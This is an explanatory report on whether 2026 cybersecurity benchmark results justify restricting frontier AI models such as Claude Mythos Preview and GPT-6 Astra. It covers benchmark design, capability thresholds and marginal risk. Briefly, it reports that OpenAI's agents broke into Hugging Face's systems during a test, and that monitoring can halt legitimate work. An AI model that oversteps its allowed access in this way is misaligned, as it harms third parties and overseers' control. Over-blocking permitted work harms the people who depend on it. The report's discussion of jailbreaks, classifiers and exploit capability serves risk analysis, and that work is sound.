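# Whether Benchmark Results Justify Restricting Access to Frontier AI Models

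## What a restricted model is and how benchmarks compare it with public ones

A restricted AI model is a model, or a version of one, that its developer or a government limits to selected users. A public model is one that anyone can use through an app or a paid interface, or can download. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted some of their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, and in June the US government imposed its own limits. Most of these limits concerned cybersecurity, because developers and officials feared that the models would help people break into computer systems.

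Arguments for restricting a model usually start from what it can do. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's technical report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic wrote that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it to keep the model from general sale, as quoted by the vendor WaveSpeedAI. Much of the evidence for such an increase comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers and outside testers use to compare models. Whether benchmark scores can justify keeping a model from the public depends on what the developer restricts and what the scores measure.

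OpenAI set a precedent for restricting a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November.

### Forms of restriction

The simplest form of restriction is withholding, where the developer finishes a model but does not offer it for general use. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause seems narrower than that headline suggests, because Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a hold on "some" frontier models until Anthropic's misuse-detection systems improve.

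A developer can also give a model to partners of its own choosing. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April, when it formed Project Glasswing, a group of technology and security companies that would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software, as CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* recounts. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* gives the criterion for the partners who joined later: a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and for most of them Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The system card ran to 244 pages, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not selling. Outsiders could read a great many results for a model that they had no means of running. (Danger may not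 have been the only motive. R&D World, a trade magazine, suspected that a shortage of computing capacity also shaped the decision.)

In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everybody and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 has safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and outputs for danger. When they detect a risky request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, which developers call a fallback. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5. According to its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, everyone who already had Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5.

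Other developers run standing programmes for vetted users. OpenAI's Daybreak Red is a tier for authorised security work such as penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's systems with permission to find weak points. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI opened the model to selected customers of that tier in November. The "Critical" rating refers to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or government says extra safeguards or limits apply. OpenAI had rated its previous cyber model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, one level lower, at "High".

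Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, has more than 650 partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, so "restricted" can describe a fairly large group. Gemini 4 Argon went first to selected Fairwind partners, who may not resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a later cyber model, "gemini-4-neon-cyber-permissive", as generally available, but only for defensive work on the Fairwind allowlist. The same day's notes list the ordinary Gemini 4 Neon without mentioning an allowlist. Judging by the names, Google is restricting a looser setting of a model that other customers can also use.

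Governments can restrict access to a model by nationality. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that a US directive in June barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by taking both offline. Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, so the government, not the developer, controlled the list.

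GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, combined several of these forms. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), said that a limited set of organisations would get access first and paying users would follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned looser cyber safeguards for users in its Daybreak programme.

The table lists the main cases up to the start of December 2026, by date of announcement. A model can exist for some time before it is announced. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of Anthropic.

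| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners | R&D World |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Everybody, behind safety classifiers | Axios |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Existing users of Mythos Preview | ITPro |
| About 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, after the ban on foreign nationals | O'Brien |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | O'Brien |
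| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | Customers approved by the US administration | O'Brien |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations, then paying users, with advanced cyber requests refused | OpenAI |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Selected Fairwind partners | Business Today |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | The Indian Express |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Updates to the June pair | Tech Trenches |
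| 23 November | Gemini 4 Neon for cyber | Approved defensive work on the Fairwind allowlist | Google Cloud |
| 30 November | Some new Anthropic models | No general release until misuse detection improves | Business Today |

Every entry presupposes that the developer runs the model on computers it controls and hands out access. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards, withdraw the model. A developer who publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and run, loses all of that for every copy. Toh and Jain also separate two decisions that public argument tends to run together, namely how capable a system may become and who may obtain a given capability. The limits in the table are decisions about who may obtain it. (Anthropic's six-week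 delay to its next training run, which it announced along with the November hold, concerns how capable systems may become.)

### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark needs tasks and a rule for what counts as success. The appendix to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the rules for about fifteen cybersecurity tests, and the rules differ a good deal. CyberGym contains 1,507 vulnerabilities (software weaknesses) from real programs. The model gets a description of one and must write code that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same code doesn't crash a repaired version of the program, since otherwise the model may have triggered a different flaw.

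ExploitGym requires more, because the model must use the flaw to run arbitrary code on the target, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution. The model proves this by reading a secret string, and it scores one for success and zero otherwise. ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, gives partial credit on a scale of 16 abilities, with arbitrary code execution at the top. A model that got exactly halfway up the scale on every flaw would score 50% under ExploitBench's rule and zero under ExploitGym's.

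The choice of measure also affects results from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built one with 32 steps. CMS reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and the public model Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16, and that only Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack. Opus 4.6 therefore got almost three-quarters as far on average, but had no completed attacks. Both comparisons are accurate, so people arguing for or against restriction can choose the one that supports their case.

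Testers must also decide how many attempts to allow. AISI reports "pass@1", the success rate on a single try. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, which tests attacks on programs that hold cryptocurrency, uses pass@8: the model passes a task if any of eight tries works. OpenAI reports pass@16 for its own cyber ranges. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p at each try, and the tries are independent, then

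pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 20% chance of success per try has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries and a 97% chance in sixteen. Averages over a whole benchmark rise less than this because some tasks stay out of reach however often the model tries. Which figure matters depends on the attack. Someone working on their own copy of the target can retry many times, so the sixteen-try figure (pass@16) is a better guide to their chances. An intruder in a monitored network may get only one try, which makes the single-try rate more relevant.

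Then there is the question of resources. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and a tester caps how many a model may spend. For AISI's ranges, Epoch AI used almost only runs with a budget of 100 million tokens. The harness, meaning the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and retries, matters too. More time or more tools will usually raise a score, which is unsurprising. What is easier to miss is that they can change the distance between two models, in either direction. The scores that R&D World compiled from Anthropic's system card include two tests with a change of set-up, one of work at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and one of expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam):

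| Test and set-up | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 (public) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 6.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, longer time limit | 92.1 | 75.3 | 16.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8 | 39.8 | 17.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 52.1 | 12.6 |

The difference between two models' scores depends on the set-up in which they are tested. Extra time more than doubled the restricted model's lead on one test, and tools cut its lead by a quarter on the other.

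Saturated benchmarks tend to understate the gap between models. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and any better model would score the same. The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%, because some tasks have faulty descriptions or no solution. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of its 898 flaws permit arbitrary code execution, so Epoch AI rescaled the results to a ceiling of 65%, or about 584 flaws. A model that exploited 400 flaws would have a raw score of 45%, but it would have exploited 69% of the flaws estimated to be exploitable.

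The last choice is which model to compare against. For decisions about restricting access, the relevant capability gap is between the restricted model and the best public model of the same date. Developers often compare a new model with their own previous one, which can give a very different number. In R&D World's compilation of scores on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos Preview scored 97.6, far above Opus 4.6 at 42.3 but only slightly above GPT-5.4 at 95.2. On CyberGym, which is much closer to the reason for the restriction, the compilation gives 0.83 for Mythos Preview and 0.67 for Opus 4.6, but no figure for GPT-5.4 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those April CyberGym figures therefore show Anthropic's progress over its own earlier model, but not how far it was ahead of its rivals' public models.

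### Combining tests into one index

Average scores are not comparable when models have taken different tests. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%. A's average is 60% and B's is 50%, even though B did better on the only test they both took.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Each model gets one ability number C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

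expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When ability equals difficulty, the model should score one half. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the known scores. Scores from models tested on both the easy test and the hard one show how far apart the two are in difficulty, so the index can place model B even though it wasn't given the easy test. The method can also handle different rules on the number of attempts. Scoring by pass@16 makes a benchmark easier, but this doesn't distort the comparison if every model on it gets sixteen tries. OpenAI changed the set-up of one of its hacking tests between its o3 and GPT-5 models, so Epoch AI treats the results as two sets.

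Its cybersecurity version, the Cyber-ECI, uses a modified form of this method. Epoch AI plots the index against time, fits a line to earlier models and measures how much sooner a new model reached its score than the line predicted. Mythos Preview was about seven months early. Months are a more meaningful unit than points on a test, but any errors in the underlying test results carry over into the estimate. Some of these results come from public leaderboards, others from developers' reports on their own models, and a few from values read off published charts. The security company XBOW supplied results for six models on a private test whose details Epoch AI could not confirm. The index also depends on which tests are included, and only one of them is explicitly about defence.

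### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Most of the tests in the Cyber-ECI measure how well a model builds exploits, which is only half of what an attacker needs. Epoch AI distinguishes vulnerability discovery from exploit development. Discovery means finding a weakness, such as a line of code that lets too much data overwrite neighbouring memory (a buffer overflow). Exploit development means finding the exact input that uses this weakness to take control of the machine. Many flaws only allow an attacker to crash the program.

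CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench give the model a description of the flaw, which removes most of the work of finding it. SCONE-Bench requires the model to find the flaw and exploit it. So does the version of CVE-Bench that OpenAI runs, where the model must attack a web application without its source code or a hint about the flaw. A high score on either of these two tests does not show which skill improved.

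Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code alone. The remaining evidence comes mostly from the field, such as counts of the flaws that companies reported after they got access to Mythos Preview. Those counts depend on effort as well as ability. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Controlled comparisons supply the evidence on exploits but little of the evidence on discovery, so a claim that a model is "better at hacking" has to be split into those two skills before anyone can check it.

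Finding flaws and exploiting them are skills that help each other. A model that can build a working exploit can confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which spares human reviewers many false alarms. This helps defenders as well as attackers.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the relevant measure for decisions about access. It is the expected harm if the developer releases a model minus the expected harm if it does not. None of these scores measures that harm. Some harm is expected even without release, because attackers had scanners, exploit kits and public AI models before April 2026 and will keep them whatever Anthropic decides about Mythos.

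Comparing a restricted model with public ones helps show how much risk its release would add. If a restricted model finds nearly every flaw in a program but a free model does too, releasing the restricted one would add little risk in discovery, even if its score is alarming. If it can also turn those flaws into working attacks and the free model cannot, release would give attackers a capability they lacked. The gap also changes as public models improve, so a gap measured in April is weak evidence of the gap in October, when better public models are on sale.

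The size of a capability gap does not determine the marginal risk of releasing a model. A wide lead in olympiad mathematics adds no obvious danger, but a narrow lead on a cyber range could add a lot if it lets a model finish an attack that would otherwise stall at step 30. Marginal risk also depends on which version is released. Releasing Fable 5 behind classifiers adds only the harm that gets past them, which may be far less than the underlying model could do without them.

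The baseline should include software that doesn't use a language model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out in April that Anthropic had compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models but had published no comparison with established code-analysis tools such as Coverity and Semgrep, according to R&D World. Security teams already used such tools to look for flaws, so without that comparison the scores could not show how much Mythos Preview added.

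## The case that a measured jump in capability justifies restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that a large enough jump in capability is a reason to keep a model from the public for a time, even if nobody has measured how much harm its release would add. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, the company wrote that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and warned that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, put it more bluntly: selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits for essentially all the software on Earth". (A zero-day is a flaw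 that the software's own developers do not yet know about.)

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The new model can do something dangerous that public models cannot.
2. A release is hard to undo.
3. Defenders gain from using the model before attackers can.
4. So the developer should start with a small group of users and widen access later.

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it at any time, but release is still hard to undo because users keep what they have already obtained from the model. Anthropic's security researchers reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. If Anthropic had sold access to the model in April and withdrawn it in May, an attacker could have collected working exploits in those weeks and used them long afterwards.

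Carlini and colleagues use the history of fuzzers to argue that defenders benefit from a head start. Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge amounts of random input and watch for crashes. Some people feared that they would mainly help attackers. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course "eventually", because defenders can use them to repair code before it ships. In the short term, they think attackers could gain the advantage if developers release such models carelessly. This argument supports a temporary restriction that gives defenders access first. Anthropic said that its eventual goal was to offer models of this class at scale.

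The premise about public models carries the most weight, because without it withholding the new model mostly handicaps defenders.

### Anthropic's evidence on Mythos Preview

Anthropic supported its decision mainly by comparing Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time. The table combines results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and from the security researchers. For the OSS-Fuzz rows, Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and used a five-step scale to grade the worst crash it could cause.

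| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 77.8% | 53.4% | Anthropic |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 0.83 | 0.67 | Anthropic |
| OSS-Fuzz, crashes on the two lowest steps | 595 | About 250 to 275 | Carlini and colleagues |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control of the program's execution | 10 | 0 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Working exploits for Firefox 147 | 181 | 2 | Carlini and colleagues |

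The difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is larger on tests that are closer to a finished attack. Mythos Preview scored about a quarter higher at reproducing known flaws, but it produced 90 times as many Firefox exploits. The case for restriction depends mostly on the exploit results.

The Firefox figure needs qualifying. According to the system card, the model started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and the target lacked the browser's sandbox (the barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer). Almost every successful run used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it could use four distinct bugs to gain full control, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably. That gap is smaller than 181 against two, but an attacker needs only one reliable exploit.

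Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This may matter more to the argument for restriction than any score, because it suggests that the model enables more people to attack, as well as speeding up those who already could.

None of these results came from a public benchmark for writing exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that no existing one was difficult enough when Anthropic made its decision. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared over the following weeks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model managed it once in the same harness. One rival succeeded on two flaws with its own harness. So the public benchmarks for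 exploits supported the decision after the event. In April, Anthropic had its own tests, the new flaws the model had found, and outside testing. (The UK institute's findings, in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also describe a "step up" over earlier models.)

Anthropic's own rules did not require the restriction either. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, meaning harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from that policy, and Anthropic rates the model's catastrophic risk as low in the same card. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because its leaders judged that a wave of cyberattacks would be bad enough to justify doing so, although no score had crossed a threshold they had set in advance.

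### Project Glasswing as a head start

Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic watched for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, since defenders need to build exploits too. For models on general sale, it planned to block most exploit development and uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms.

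According to Carlini and colleagues, the thousand runs that uncovered a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000. The credits, at their maximum of $100 million, would therefore pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. But repair is slower than searching, and finding more flaws does not help defenders much if nobody has time to fix them. Anthropic hired professionals to check reports by hand before sending them to the software's maintainers, who then had to write and distribute a fix. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, which is small next to the credits.

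The length of the head start therefore matters. Anthropic promised to publish the details of its withheld findings within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Fable 5 went on general sale nine weeks after Glasswing began, well inside that period. From then on, Anthropic relied on Fable 5's classifiers to protect software that maintainers had not yet repaired.

Access later widened, roughly as the argument recommends. In October, Anthropic opened an expanded three-tier verification programme that security professionals can apply to, and moved Glasswing's members into one of the tiers.

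### Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

In biology and chemistry, Anthropic does use thresholds it set in advance. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. A model reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help a group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, use novel weapons to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

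Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1. The model could give specific, usable information and might save even experts a lot of time. Anthropic therefore applied safety classifiers in this area, with exemptions only for approved users, and judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. In one trial, biology PhD graduates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and none produced a plan without critical flaws. Specialists who tested the model found it good at drawing together published work but poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. However, it was the first model to nearly match leading experts on a test of designing biological sequences, which is some evidence against the conclusion.

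Anthropic conceded that, under a literal reading of CB-2, Mythos Preview and many other models already give "significant help" to such teams simply by making them more productive. It interpreted the phrase more narrowly, as help closer to having a world-leading expert always on call, and said it would probably revise the text.

In April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the jump in its cyber capability. Anthropic did not consider the model's smaller gains in biology enough reason to restrict it, because it believed that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if the model were on general sale.

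### How OpenAI turns test results into limits

OpenAI wrote its cyber thresholds down before it had a model that reached them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

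- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person supplies only a general goal.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High capability threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

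OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, then reviews the results. It can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper tests by experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Astra went through this process in August. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model.

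The evidence for that designation shows how little a benchmark can establish at this level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built a version from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw to exploit, and the first Critical condition is about unknown ones, so even a perfect score could not show that Astra met it. Astra did find and use two zero-days during the newer test, without being asked to. The expert-led tests were more relevant. In these, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and separately took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. The definition requires "many" such systems, but OpenAI's published examples cover one browser and one operating system, so the designation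 rests partly on judgement or on unpublished tests.

OpenAI released Astra despite the label. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days after the label was applied, introduced Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI kept advanced cyber work limited to a small group of testers, with defenders to get access later through Daybreak Blue, another tier of the Daybreak programme. Everyone else got the version that refuses such work. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try many times, which is a reason to have monitoring as well as refusals.

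OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Both companies also let competition affect their limits. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's February 2026 policy made a pause depend on its lead over rivals. Both policies fit the idea of marginal risk, and neither company treats capability alone as decisive.

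### Acting before the evidence is in

In its statement of 7 August, OpenAI applied the precautionary rule that a developer who cannot rule out a dangerous capability must act as though the model has it. OpenAI had earlier taken the same approach to the lower threshold, planning as though each new model could reach High. Anthropic treats CB-1 similarly.

The reasoning is about expected costs. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, H the harm to expect from an unrestricted release if it does, and c the cost of restricting it. If the restriction would prevent the harm, it is worth imposing when

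p × H > c

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as a delay, the developer should delay unless it can get the probability that the model has the capability below 1%. A test that merely makes the capability look unlikely is not enough. The rule is much less attractive if the restriction lasts for years or if the harm is modest.

A weakness of the rule is that "cannot rule out" gives no value for p. A tester may fail to rule out a capability because the model is strong or because the test is poor. Anthropic's system card notes that Mythos Preview saturated many of the company's most objective tests, which left the company with noisier evidence such as trends and staff opinions. As more tests saturate, developers will be able to rule out less, and the rule will apply to more models whether or not they are dangerous. OpenAI also treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model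 can do, which makes it even harder to rule out a capability.

The rule produced a false alarm with GPT-2. In thezvi's view, the model turned out to be harmless, although the worry was reasonable at the time. Better tests can reduce the harm from such mistakes. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm designation for Astra, so a false alarm would have meant a few weeks of restricted work.

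Safeguards have drawbacks even when the concern behind them is justified. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring might stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through OpenAI's API stops. Some of the affected users will be defenders, whom the restriction is supposed to help.

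### The objection that danger sells

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how good the model is. Outsiders cannot try a restricted model, so the claim is hard to disprove. The developer may have other reasons to restrict access, such as the shortage of computing capacity that R&D World suspected at Anthropic.

Carlini and colleagues accepted that some of their claims were difficult to verify, so they published cryptographic hashes of the reports they were withholding. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and changing the document changes the string. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can check that it is the same one Anthropic had in April. The hashes do not confirm that the thousands of other flaws exist or are as serious as Anthropic believes, though hired experts who checked 198 of the reports agreed exactly with the model's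 severity rating in 89% of cases.

The developers also gave up revenue, time and computing power to be cautious. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale, and it gave away credits and cash. The credits probably cost it less than their face value, and they introduced large companies to a model that Anthropic would then sell them at $125 per million tokens of output. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful work, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

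Not everything OpenAI gave up is evidence against the marketing objection. The two-week pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI would have had to tighten its security after that regardless of what it said about Astra.

These costs make it unlikely that the restrictions were only publicity. Publicity may still have played a part, since a company can believe its model is dangerous and also profit from saying so. The details Anthropic published against its own interest are better evidence of good faith. According to the system card, Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. The network it did take over had weak security and no active defenders.

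## The case that the capability is already widely available

Opponents of restriction argue that public models already have the dangerous capability. If a public model does nearly the same job, an attacker who cannot get the restricted one will use the public one and lose little. Defenders lose more because they follow terms of use, wait for approval and accept refusals, so a restriction would mostly stop defenders.

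If public models are good enough substitutes for attackers, they should be good enough for most defenders too, and the restriction does defenders little harm. Opponents of the restriction therefore need to explain why substitutes serve attackers better. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, says sophisticated attackers had built capable systems out of several models long before Mythos, while defenders who relied on a single supervised model may be less able to do so. Another possible reason is that a public model behind safety classifiers may refuse legitimate security work, while an attacker can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider watching. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, points to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that a researcher has already used to find new vulnerabilities.

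### What small models recognised

AISLE is a company that uses AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased in April. All eight detected the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including a model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on what happens when a number grows so large that it wraps around, and one of the eight identified the whole chain of errors.

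Fort gave the models the flawed function itself, so they did not have to search a codebase for it. He also gave them some background on where the function's input came from and, in some cases, a hint, such as to consider wraparound. Each model answered in a single response, without tools. Fort says that these results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He adds that a well-designed system narrows the search in the same way before querying the model, and that AISLE's and Anthropic's systems both do this.

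But a system that checks thousands of functions also needs a model that recognises safe code. After a reader raised this point, Fort showed most of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, usually three times each, and assigned the grades in the table.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Called the repaired code safe | Grade on OpenBSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 | A+ |
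| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ |

In 13 of 19 runs, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have passed the FreeBSD test, so the model's score of eight out of eight is weak evidence. If a real search covers 10,000 functions, only one of them flawed, and the model wrongly flags 5% of the others, someone has to sort through about 500 false alarms to find the flaw.

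An attacker needs only one good substitute, though, and GPT-OSS-120b did well in all three columns. But on a simpler exercise, it rated harmless Java code as critical, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20b answered correctly. Fort calls this pattern "jagged" because no model is best at every security task.

Vidoc Security ran a test closer to a real search. It put two public models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, into an open-source coding agent and had them review programs in chunks. Vidoc reports reproducing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD findings and one in Botan, a cryptography library, but describes its overall results as mixed. The testers knew beforehand that each program contained a flaw.

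AISLE's record supports the substitution argument better than its test does. Since mid-2025 the company has found more than 180 vulnerabilities in the real codebases of over 30 projects, without anyone pointing out the flaws first. Fort says the company used a range of models and that Anthropic's did not consistently do best. He concludes that the advantage comes from the system around the model and the expertise built into that system.

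That conclusion can also support restriction. If finding flaws with a cheap model requires a system built by experts, most would-be attackers don't have one. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's users needed no such expertise.

The other reply to AISLE is that its tests did not show the models could build working exploits. Fort asked the models how they would attack FreeBSD, and they produced plausible plans that nobody tested. None of them found how Mythos Preview had fitted a large attack into a small space, and Fort accepts that this sets Mythos apart. Anthropic describes a similar divide on ExploitBench, where every model could trigger the flaws it was given but only Opus 4.6 and later models made progress towards taking control. Fort answers that defenders need to find and repair flaws far more often than they need exploits. He may be right, but that would also mean defenders lose less when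 a developer withholds a model whose main advantage is in building exploits.

### The curl result

curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over networks, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, described what happened when someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned its 178,000 lines of code. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. It classed three as false positives, because they concerned behaviour that the documentation already described, and the last as an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts all four as false positives.) The model also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them.

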